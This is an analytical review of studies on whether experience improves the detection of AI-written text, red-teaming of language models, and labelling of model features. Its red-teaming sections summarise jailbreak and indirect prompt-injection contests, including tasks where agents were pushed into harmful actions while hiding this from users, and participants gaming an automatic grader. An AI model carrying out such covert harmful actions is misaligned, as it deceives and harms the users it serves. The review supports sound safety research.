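Suppose that five people each catch 92.7 per cent of AI articles, the experts' average in the first batch, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on an article does not make another's more likely. The majority is right when at least three of them are right. The chance that all five are right is 0.927⁵, or 0.685. The chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.927⁴ × 0.073, or 0.270, because any one of the five could be wrong. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.927³ × 0.073², or 0.042, because there are ten possible pairs who could be wrong.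 These add up to 0.997, so the majority misses only about one AI article in 290, compared with about one in 14 for each reader.

If all five experts missed the same articles, the majority vote would also catch 92.7 per cent. The experts relied on different clues, which made this less likely. Only Annotator 1 noticed that models keep reusing the same names (an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude's). Annotator 4 paid attention to how an article flowed, and Annotator 5 to whether the quotations sounded natural. Given each expert's error rates in each batch, independent errors would produce about 1.3 wrong majority verdicts in 300. The experts produced one, so there is no sign that they tended to err on the same articles.

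Judging individually, the experts gave 140 wrong verdicts out of 1,500, or about one in eleven. The best expert made 12 mistakes over the 300 articles and the worst made 64. The individual error rates are the relevant ones because a teacher who suspects a student's essay usually judges it without other judges.

### The case of Annotator 3

Annotator 3, the least accurate of the five experts, made most of their mistakes in the last two batches. This annotator was a copyeditor and proofreader who used ChatGPT every day. The table shows the share of AI articles that Annotator 3 caught in each batch, beside the average for the other four experts.

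| Source of the AI articles | Annotator 3 | Other four experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| o1-pro | 16.7% | 95.0% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 0% | 92.5% |

During the study, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Russell and colleagues used its o1-pro version for the fourth batch. For the fifth, they paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that a reader with the guidebook would not recognise as machine-written. They call this humanising the text.

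Annotator 3 treated informal language, including contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually", as a sign of a human author. This caused no problems with the earlier models, but o1-pro often wrote that way. Annotator 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the second and third batches, two thirds of those for o1-pro and 83 per cent of those for its humanised articles. In the last batch, Annotator 3 labelled all 30 AI articles and 29 of the 30 human articles as human. That gave 29 correct answers out of 60, one fewer than labelling every article human would have given.

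Without feedback, Annotator 3 had no way to find out that the rule had stopped working. Strong results on the first three batches did not predict the failure on the fourth. This happened to one expert in a sample of only five, which is too small to show how common such failures are.

The other four still caught most of the AI articles, but some of them wrongly flagged more human articles as AI-written. Annotator 1 flagged 7 of the 30 human articles in the last batch, after flagging none in the second or third. Annotator 2, who had never used Claude, caught only 80 per cent of the AI articles in the Claude batch and flagged 30 per cent of the human ones. Lack of practice with Claude is not enough to explain this result, because three other experts who had never used it each caught at least 96.7 per cent of the AI articles.

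### Where the skill could come from

Russell and colleagues gave the experts no training and did not test how they had become so good. The experts' work may already have given them the feedback they needed. An editor who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that a model wrote it, so hundreds of drafts give the editor hundreds of correctly labelled examples to compare with writing by people. This would meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of clear feedback, except that the editor learns the answer before making a judgment rather than after. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for calculations would see fewer examples and have less reason to study the wording.

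Selection could produce the same result. People with a good ear for prose may be more likely to become editors, and the screening kept only those who were good at this task.

An experiment in the Czech Republic shows that people can quickly learn to recognise AI-generated text from labelled examples. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 people pairs of Czech passages of about 100 words. One passage came from a published collection and the other was GPT-4o's attempt to continue the same source in the same style. Each person judged which passage was human in 17 pairs. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned the answer after each pair, and they were right 65.1 per cent of the time. The others, who saw no results until the end, were right 55.4 per cent. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about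 5 per cent from one pair to the next, while the other group showed no reliable change.

People tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and feedback taught them to rely less on this poor clue. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, they were about three times as high. People without feedback also did worst when they were most confident, scoring below 50 per cent on those answers. This problem had largely disappeared in the feedback group.

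The Czech study also provides evidence that using AI is not enough. Participants reported how often they worked with it on an eight-point scale from never to every day. Milička and colleagues expected frequent users to do better, but frequency did not significantly predict accuracy in either group. The estimate for people without feedback is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a more than twofold difference in the odds of a correct answer between the ends of the scale. The question also did not separate people who edit a model's prose from people who use it for other things, so the result does not contradict Russell and colleagues, whose daily user in finance also did poorly.

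### Other tests of experienced readers

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. In this study, 19 researchers and practitioners who worked with language models judged about 9,000 examples in nine languages, each in their native language. Their average accuracy was 87.6 per cent. Readers of Chinese answers to online questions were right almost every time, even though most of them had not been shown labelled examples first.

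In most of these tests, people saw a human text and a machine text together and had to say which was which. That is easier than judging one text alone. Under a standard statistical model, a reader who classifies 80 per cent of single texts correctly would classify 88 per cent of pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues excluded people with little experience, so they could not measure the effect of experience. Some of the readers had also spent a year or two researching how to detect machine text, which is more specialised than using a chatbot often.

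Experience did not help with every kind of text. One reader judged 900 single tweets in Arabic dialects and got 50.1 per cent right. Another compared human and machine versions of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and got 50.7 per cent. Tweets contain few clues because they are short. Wang and colleagues think machine versions of Wikipedia articles are hard to tell from the originals because models were trained on a great deal of Wikipedia.

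Knowing the subject of a text seems to help readers recognise AI writing less than knowing how models write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes one study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI passages and 64 per cent of human ones in academic writing, and another in which 45 mental health clinicians could not distinguish a model's psychological advice from an expert's. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, 35 medical and humanities experts compared essays in pairs and got 48 of 69 pairs (70 per cent) right. Their years of teaching experience made no significant difference. None of these groups was chosen for experience with language models, so their modest scores are consistent with the much higher scores in the two studies of people who had that experience.

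*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people could not tell machine-written news from human-written news, but the study is less informative than its size suggests. Models wrote about 98 per cent of the passages, which leaves few human-written ones for comparison. The counts are also puzzling, because 2,318 judgments is about two per person, but Loth and colleagues say that everyone judged at least five passages. People who said they were more familiar with fake news were more accurate, with a correlation of .35. Loth and colleagues also asked about familiarity with AI, which is more relevant here, but do not report how it related to accuracy.

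### Text from the 2026 models

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. There is no known test of experienced readers on text from the leading 2026 models, so the experts' results may not hold for what people read today.

There is indirect evidence that such text still contains clues. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2025 study, tested whether language models could detect AI writing. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English. In another test, the researchers generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each company's models must still have written in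 a recognisable way.

The models' explanations also included features that earlier researchers had found in AI writing, so a person could describe and look for at least some of the clues. But a model may be combining many faint clues that a human reader would miss. Annotator 3's results are a reason for caution, because this expert missed 25 of o1-pro's 30 articles even though they contained enough clues for the other four experts to catch nearly all of them.

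## Do experienced red-teamers find more failures than newcomers?

Newcomers can often make a weakly defended model misbehave in a single session. Against well-defended models, a few people do far better than the rest. It is harder to tell whether experience explains this gap, because most contests don't record how much red-teaming participants had done before.

Experience has a good chance of becoming skill here, because attackers usually see at once whether the model refused.

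### Crowdworkers and self-rated experts

Anthropic ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It asked 324 American crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in short conversations. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35 per cent of them successful. Some 50 workers made about 80 per cent of the attempts, or roughly 620 each, compared with 28 each for the rest.

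Workers who made many attempts were not necessarily skilled. Anthropic paid most workers for every five conversations they completed, which rewarded speed, and some reused one formula with small changes to finish more tasks. Ganguli and colleagues also found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. They estimated this with a statistical model that included an individual effect for each worker, and measured each conversation's result by the assistant's most harmful reply, as scored by a separate model.

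So crowdworkers differed in ability as well as in effort, but the study doesn't show why. The researchers did not know what expertise the workers had. They also ranked workers by number of attempts and by effectiveness in separate charts, so readers can't tell whether the 50 most prolific workers were among the most effective. Their main results do not compare anyone's early attempts with later ones, which would have shown whether workers learned anything from 620 conversations.

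People also disagreed about what counted as success. For 1,000 of the conversations, three reviewers gave ratings in addition to the worker's own. Agreement among the four raters was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. A worker's self-reported success rate therefore depends partly on how readily they call a reply harmful.

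Anthropic's staff, who tested the models informally, found kinds of successful attack that do not appear in the workers' data. This suggests that people who know models well can find failures that hundreds of others miss, but the evidence is weak because nobody recorded how long the staff spent or how often they failed.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They classed the 46 who gave themselves 5 or less as novices and the 46 who gave themselves 6 or more as experts. Both groups had to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write a believable fake news story. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

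Experts tended to do better than novices in Yu and colleagues' study, although the researchers correctly write in their abstract that people often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". They scored each response for how much harmful detail it contained. Experts were more likely to reach scores of 2 or 3 with their best attempt, while some novices scored 0 because the model refused every time. Experts also tended to have higher totals across all their attempts.

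The researchers report no significance test for this difference. The only test in that part of the paper compares people who could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts with people who could not, and it showed no reliable difference (p = 0.116). That result could be mistaken for one about expertise. The experts may also have done better partly because they were more persistent, since each extra attempt gives another chance at a high score and each success adds to the total.

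The experts did seem to know what would fail. Of the 46 novices, 39 put the forbidden request to the model directly, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and the model refused every time. Most experts then adapted prompts that were already circulating online. The novices' ideas were more varied and included an approach that the researchers had not seen before, which worked at least once for everyone who tried it. Much of what the experts knew was information they could have passed on to a novice in a few minutes. It seems more like the two minutes of sample areas that cut N.'s errors in Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment than like trained perception.

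### A contest with one hard task

In September 2025, two companies in the security business held a ten-day contest. HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay outside hackers to report flaws, and Hack The Box trains people in hacking. There were 11 tasks, most of which required contestants to get protected information out of a chatbot. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed the records. Of the 504 teams that registered, 217 solved at least one task. Of these active teams, 213 (98 per cent) solved the easiest task and 74 (34 per cent) solved the last and hardest. (Bozdemir and colleagues use "teams" and "players" interchangeably, so a team may often have been one person.)

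The 98 per cent figure makes the easiest task look easier than it was, because it covers only active teams. A team counted as active only if it had solved at least one task, and a team that solved only one probably solved the easiest. Among all registered teams, 42 per cent solved it. Some of the others may have tried and failed, and some may never have tried.

Bozdemir and colleagues sort the active teams into "experience tiers" by how many tasks each team solved during the contest, not by its members' prior experience. Of the 124 teams that solved ten or more tasks, 73 solved the last one, compared with 1 of the other 93 teams. The comparison is partly circular, because solving the last task counts towards the ten.

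The published counts make it possible to remove the circularity. In the top group, 73 teams solved the last task, and 72 of those solved all 11 tasks, so only one missed another task. The 51 teams in the top group that failed the last task must have solved the other ten to get there. So 123 teams solved the other ten tasks, and 72 of them also solved the last.

| How the teams are divided | Stronger teams that solved the last task | Weaker teams that solved it |
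|---|---|---|
| By solves on all 11 tasks (ten or more, or fewer) | 73 of 124 (59%) | 1 of 93 (1%) |
| By solves on the other ten tasks (all, or fewer) | 72 of 123 (59%) | 2 of 94 (2%) |

The gap is almost as large without the circularity. Weaker teams giving up does not fully explain it either. Of the 93 teams with fewer than ten solves, 46 opened the last task, and only one of them solved it.

Some teams also had an advantage across the whole contest. Of the 217 teams, 72 solved all 11 tasks. If every team had been equally good, and success on one task was unrelated to success on another, only about 6 teams (2.7 per cent, the product of the 11 solve rates) would have done so. The advantage may have been skill, but it could also have been more free time, more people on the team or more determination.

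None of these is the same as experience, and the platform's records do not show how experienced anyone was. The time from the start of the contest to a team's first solved task varied widely, mostly because teams started playing at different times. Sixty-eight teams took more than a day counted from the start of the contest, but only 11 took that long counted from when they opened their first task, and 158 needed less than an hour. Bozdemir and colleagues suggest that the spread reflects a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers, though they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that most of it came from when teams started.

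### Did people improve during a larger contest?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger contest, which gives better evidence of how success changes with practice. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. Contestants attacked agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email or editing code. They had to make an agent do something harmful, and usually also had to keep its final message to the user from revealing this.

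The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants averaged about 585 attempts and 19 successes each, but Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of people, whom they describe as skilled, made a large share of the contributions.

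The concentration alone does not show skill. If everyone succeeded at the same rate of once in 31 attempts, a person who made 3,100 attempts would have about 100 successes and a person who made 31 would have about one. Showing a difference in skill would require comparing each person's success rate on the same targets.

There is better evidence of skill in how widely some people's attacks worked. The researchers looked for attacks that succeeded in several scenarios with only small changes in wording, and they found five families of them. Four of the five families each came entirely from one person, a different person in each case. The largest contained 63 successful attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and against 9 of the 13 models. The person behind it had found something general that hundreds of other contestants had missed. But it would be wrong to treat the 63 successes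 as 63 separate demonstrations of skill, since they mostly repeat one discovery. (Automated attackers are now strong competition, as *GPT-Red*, a 2026 paper, reports that *GPT-Red* (2026) beat this contest's human attacks on average, though its developers do not claim that it is better than people in general.)

Contestants had plenty of feedback, since they saw the agent's response immediately and could ask for a verdict on any attempt. Even so, the success rate for each model stayed roughly constant, with successes rising almost linearly with the number of attempts. If everyone had been improving and nothing else had changed, the success rate would have risen.

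But the organisers released scenarios in waves and contestants chose which ones to attack, so a steady success rate could hide improvement. Suppose a contestant succeeds in 4 per cent of her attempts on easy scenarios, then moves a week later to harder ones, where she would at first have succeeded in only 2 per cent. If practice has meanwhile doubled her chance of success on any given scenario, she still succeeds in 4 per cent. Newcomers joining late would also pull the average down. The researchers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario, so people could not raise their rate by resubmitting something that had worked.

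Some of the lines did become steeper for a while. Dziemian and colleagues think this may have happened when contestants discovered an effective approach and reused it elsewhere. That is a kind of learning, but it comes from finding a trick rather than improving steadily, and others can copy the trick once they hear about it.

The constant rate therefore doesn't show how much any one person learned. It is evidence against a large improvement among most contestants, unless they chose harder scenarios at about the same pace as they improved. People with different amounts of red-teaming experience could enter the contest, but the main results are divided by model and type of agent, not by experience. The organisers gave the full data to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Anyone with access could follow individual contestants through scenarios of similar difficulty, which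 would test learning much better than the overall rate does.

### When does a gap in skill show?

One explanation for these mixed results is that skill makes little difference when a model is very easy to break and matters more when it is hard to break. The invented figures below show how this could happen. In them, an experienced red-teamer is three times as likely as a newcomer to succeed on each attempt, and both have 20 attempts.

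| Target | Experienced, one attempt | Newcomer, one attempt | Experienced, at least once in 20 | Newcomer, at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended | 90% | 30% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Well defended | 3% | 1% | 46% | 18% |
| Almost unbreakable | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

A newcomer with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 0.82 probability (0.99²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row, and so a 0.18 probability of succeeding at least once. The advantage in skill is the same in every row, but a researcher who records only whether each person ever succeeded will find a gap of 27 percentage points on the well-defended model and almost none on the other two. The explanation must therefore also cover tasks so hard that nearly everyone fails, where the gap vanishes again.

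The HackerOne contest fits this pattern. The 123 stronger teams solved all ten tasks other than the last and hardest, and 59 per cent of them solved that one too. Of the other 94 teams, 90 solved the easiest task and 2 solved the hardest. The stronger teams had all solved the easiest task by definition, so the gap between the groups was 4 percentage points on the easiest task and 56 on the hardest.

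The two earlier studies are a partial exception. The crowdworkers at Anthropic could often get the assistants to misbehave, yet their estimated effectiveness still varied. The novices in Yu and colleagues' study also often succeeded, but the experts still tended to get more detailed responses. Both studies measured how harmful or detailed a response was, not only whether the attempt worked. On an easy task, this kind of measure can show differences in skill that an all-or-nothing score would miss.

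In *IH-Challenge* (2026), researchers hired 127 remote workers with varied expertise to attack OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and a version trained to be more resistant. The workers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks with the original model, making about 33 attempts per task. With the more resistant version, they succeeded on only 11.7 per cent, despite making about 52 attempts per task. These figures are averages over all the workers, so they don't show whether the better workers coped with the harder target more easily than the others.

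Success rates from different contests are not comparable enough to test the explanation further by checking whether skill matters more where the rate is low. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which 7.7 per cent of prompts succeeded in practice and 83.2 per cent succeeded in official entries. The official rate was higher because people practised until something worked and then submitted it. The Gray Swan contest's success rate similarly rises from 3.2 to 12.8 per cent if the count includes only the attempts that contestants submitted for a verdict.

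Success rates also depend on how harm is judged. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red-teaming and applies eight ways of judging harm to the same set of model outputs. The choice of judge and cut-off changed the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which of two models looked harder to break. Instructions may also affect success rates. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that red-teamers tended to succeed more often when their instructions included examples and less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly. Two contests could therefore report different rates for equally skilled people attacking the same model.

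A direct test would give people with known amounts of experience the same tasks, at several levels of difficulty, and use the same judge throughout. The HackerOne contest included tasks of varying difficulty but had no record of participants' experience. Yu and colleagues measured experience roughly, and they tested only one task.

### Thousands of hours without a complete success

An Anthropic programme could have filled this gap, because its organisers knew something about participants' experience and set them a very hard task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence in which separate models screen all of Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get the protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

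The organisers invited 405 of 800 applicants, partly for their red-teaming experience. They included academic researchers, university professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and motivated newcomers. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the defence at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked on the task for 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours per active participant, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400 hours for the total.

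They submitted 113 reports. To count, an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. By that standard, no report answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the organisers required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful person answered six questions across all their reports combined.

Sharma and colleagues break these results down by report, by person and by question, but not by experience. On the main measure, newcomers and experienced contractors all failed. This is the bottom row of the invented table, and it is not evidence that experience makes no difference. The number of questions each person answered did vary, so comparing those numbers by experience might have revealed a gap that the main result could not. This early version of the defence was also unusually strict, refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary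 traffic to Claude.

The programme also shows that people can learn the wrong skill from a contest. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try again. An automatic grader marked the answers by looking for particular pieces of information. The organisers found that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading and did much less to defeat the defence. From the feedback, participants could learn quickly and accurately what would earn money, but less reliably whether they had extracted anything dangerous. In Hogarth's terms, this made the programme a somewhat wicked learning environment for red-teaming, because people could get better at satisfying the grader without getting better at breaking the model.

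### What practitioners say they know

Contest records show what people achieved but not what they were thinking. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They approached the people most active in sharing jailbreaks online and asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included a distinguished engineer, several research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

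Few of the red-teamers described anything like a method. They relied on trial and error, and one said the work felt like "hacking at something with a machete". Others called it alchemy or spellcasting, partly as a joke and partly because they often did not know why a prompt had worked. They borrowed freely from one another but were careful not to take credit for other people's ideas.

The neonatal nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example could not explain their judgments either, until researchers drew out the cues and turned them into training for new staff. Inie and colleagues drew out similar knowledge for red-teaming, sorting what people told them into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The next step would be to give newcomers the list and compare their performance with that of people who have months of practice, but no known experiment has done this. If the newcomers nearly matched the practitioners,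 the practitioners' advantage would be mostly information. If the newcomers still fell well short, practice would probably have taught something the list leaves out, such as a sense of when to abandon an approach.

The interviews cannot show whether practice made these people good at red-teaming, because the researchers looked for people who were already prominent and so were unlikely to interview anyone who had given up.

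### Does a background in security help?

In an interview with Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, Inie said that traditional cybersecurity experts had "very little advantage" with AI models. She said that anyone with a computer and a decent command of written language could get round a model's restrictions.

Thorndike and Woodworth's account of transfer makes this plausible, because the two tasks seem to have little in common. A conventional hacker usually looks for mistakes in a program's code, while a red-teamer often works entirely in ordinary language. But Inie's remark is based on interviews rather than a test, conducted when even the most dedicated red-teamers had not used ChatGPT for long. Security experts may have had little advantage then because nobody had yet built defences that their training would help them break.

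Research on untrained people supports part of her view. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a competition in which 52 people submitted 75 prompts that had led chatbots to give biased answers. Researchers tried the prompts on several models, and 53 of the prompts produced similar results. This shows that people without technical training can find real failures. The claim in the title is harder to justify, because the university's account does not mention any experts who attempted the same task. The contestants also chose which prompts to submit, so 53 out of 75 is only the share of submitted failures that researchers reproduced. The success rate for all the prompts people tried could be much lower.

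Knowing the subject may matter more than knowing about computers when looking for failures that involve stereotyping. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups each spent up to 45 minutes trying to draw harmful output from a model. They made 82 attempts, of which the researchers judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. People who have lived with a stereotype may recognise versions of it that an outsider would overlook. However, the study had no group of outsiders doing the same task, so it cannot show how much this knowledge added.

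Technical skill may be more useful when the task is harder or calls for many attempts. In HackAPrompt, contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth. Most people wrote their prompts by hand, but some teams built software to share prompts, test them in large numbers and partly automate shortening them, because shorter prompts scored higher. A programmer could build such software far more easily than someone who only writes well.

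HackerOne helped run both the 2025 contest and Anthropic's programme, so security professionals very probably took part in each, but neither set of main results separates them from the other participants. A contest organiser could easily check Inie's remark by asking people about their background when they register and comparing the groups' scores on the hardest tasks, where a difference would be easiest to see.

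## Does practice make people better at labelling the features inside a model?

Nobody has yet shown that practice makes people better at labelling the features inside a model. In the closest experiments, which used image-recognition models, people who worked with such models did little or no better than people who did not. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 comparing experienced and new labellers of language-model features found none.

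Labellers also have a harder time learning from their work than red-teamers do, because they get valid feedback only if someone tests their labels on new passages.

### Making a label

Language models contain thousands of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, for every piece of text the model reads. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

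They therefore looked for patterns across many neurons. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity of the model's 512 neurons from a larger set of features, with only a few features active at a time. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of 512 activations for a piece of text, and b is a fixed baseline. Each d is one feature's fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is that feature's strength in the text. Most of the f values are zero. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one set of 4,096 features.

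The autoencoder finds the patterns, and the labeller names each one from the passages where it is strongest. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two simple examples. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" probably has to do with mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" probably has to do with misspellings. Autoencoders for current models typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, so researchers leave most of the labelling to language models and usually inspect only about a hundred features by hand.

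### Scoring a label

To score a label, a researcher collects held-out passages, meaning passages that the labeller has not seen. The feature is active on some of them and inactive on others. Someone who has only the label then predicts which are which. In the simplest version,

score = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

In an invented example, the ten passages that most activate a feature all come from recipes, and each contains a phrase such as "two cups of flour". One labeller writes "cooking recipes", another writes "a quantity with its unit", and a third writes "English text". All three labels fit all ten passages. The researcher then tests the labels on 20 held-out passages. The feature is active on ten of these, which were chosen to cover its full range of activation strengths and include a timber order and a dose of medicine.

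| Label | Top passages it fits | Active passages predicted correctly | Inactive passages predicted correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooking recipes" | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 55% |
| "A quantity with its unit" | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| "English text" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |

The label "cooking recipes" fails to predict activity on the timber and medicine passages, and it wrongly predicts activity on two recipe passages that mention no quantities. It is right on 11 of 20 passages, which is hardly better than guessing. The top passages could not have revealed this, because the feature is active on all of them and even a label that is far too broad can fit every one.

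Researchers can also ask for a prediction of the feature's strength and correlate it with the actual strength. If active counts as 1 and inactive as 0, the correlation in this example is .12 for "cooking recipes" and .80 for "a quantity with its unit".

Even a score of 90 per cent can be misleading, because half of the passages in this test activate the feature, and a much smaller share of real text does. If a feature is active on 10 passages in 1,000, the better label would correctly pick out 9 of them. It would also wrongly pick out 99 of the other 990, so the feature would be active on only 9 of the 108 passages picked out. A labeller who wants useful feedback therefore needs to know both the score and how the researcher chose the test passages.

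### Experts and lay people

The best-known comparison of experts and lay people used a model that recognises objects in photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict what activates its internal units. (These units are groups of neurons that look for the same thing in different parts of a picture.)

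In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one of each kind. The participant chose the photograph they thought would strongly activate the unit, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the right answer. Random guessing would be right half the time. The example images were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

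In a first experiment, ten experts chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs and 82 per cent when they were synthetic images. A second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay people. The experts were familiar with this type of model or had worked with it, and most knew about synthetic images of this kind. Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44).

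An easy task can hide a difference in skill, here as in red-teaming. With nine photographs of each kind, people in the second experiment were right 91 per cent of the time, which left experts little room to do better. But with synthetic images people were right only 72 per cent of the time, and experts had no detectable advantage there either.

The small number of participants is a more serious weakness. With groups of 10 and 13, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, a very large difference. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experts. Borowski and colleagues also divided the experts by how much they knew about synthetic images. The more knowledgeable experts did worse with such images in one experiment and better in the other. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so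 both trends are weak evidence.

The lay participants may also have caught up during the session. Each participant in the second experiment answered 160 main questions and saw the correct answer after every one. Lay participants in particular said this feedback helped them learn new strategies. The comparison averages over the whole session, so it could hide an early lead by the experts that later disappeared. If that happened, the experts' experience helped them no more than an hour or two of practice with good feedback helped the lay participants.

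Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a plain square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly. The researchers recruited 323 people online and compared them with two experts, the paper's first authors.

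The experts were only 1 to 6 per cent better than the online participants. They had designed the task and were certainly trying hard, so even this small lead may not have come from experience with models. The online participants scored 66 to 67 per cent with example images and 60 per cent without them. Always picking the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63 per cent. The examples evidently contained little information that people could use, and on Kahneman and Klein's account, practice will not help much when the cues are weak.

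Participants in both experiments matched pictures but never had to describe the pattern in words, which is a large part of a labeller's job. An expert might be no better at matching pictures and still be much better at writing a description that another person can use. Labelling text may also draw on knowledge that matching pictures does not, such as recognising a programming language or a legal formula.

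### Less extreme examples

Success at this kind of task depends heavily on seeing extreme examples. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a much larger version of the matching task, with more than 1,900 online participants and 767 units from nine image models. When the examples were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model.

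The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. They kept the same example images but chose the two new photographs from less extreme positions in the unit's activations, starting with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, almost to chance with synthetic examples.

Participants might have done poorly because a unit responds to one thing when it is very active and to something else when it is less active, so the examples would not have helped them judge the new photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations declined smoothly, with no separate cluster of very high ones. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the easiest in the harder one. So a person who does well on the images that activate a unit most strongly may understand very little about how it usually behaves.

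The same study has data that might show whether practice helps. To avoid learning effects, the researchers barred people from taking part twice, but a technical fault let some do so anyway. They excluded 10,570 responses from their analysis for this reason alone, but included them in the released data. If the data show which responses came from the same person, anyone could check whether people did better the second time. The comparison would be rough, because these people had practised for only a session or two and chose to come back, but it would be more direct evidence about practice than any published result for this task.

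### One neuron with several meanings

Top examples can also mislead researchers who know language models well. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe being misled this way by examples from BERT, an early Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

Researchers gave BERT 164,246 questions from Quora and looked at those that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The top questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles or to questions with that structure. When they repeated this with sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

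Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences drawn from four collections of text. Some groups contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, others contained those that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), and the rest contained sentences chosen at random. The annotators didn't know which kind of group they were reading.

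| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron (25 groups) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
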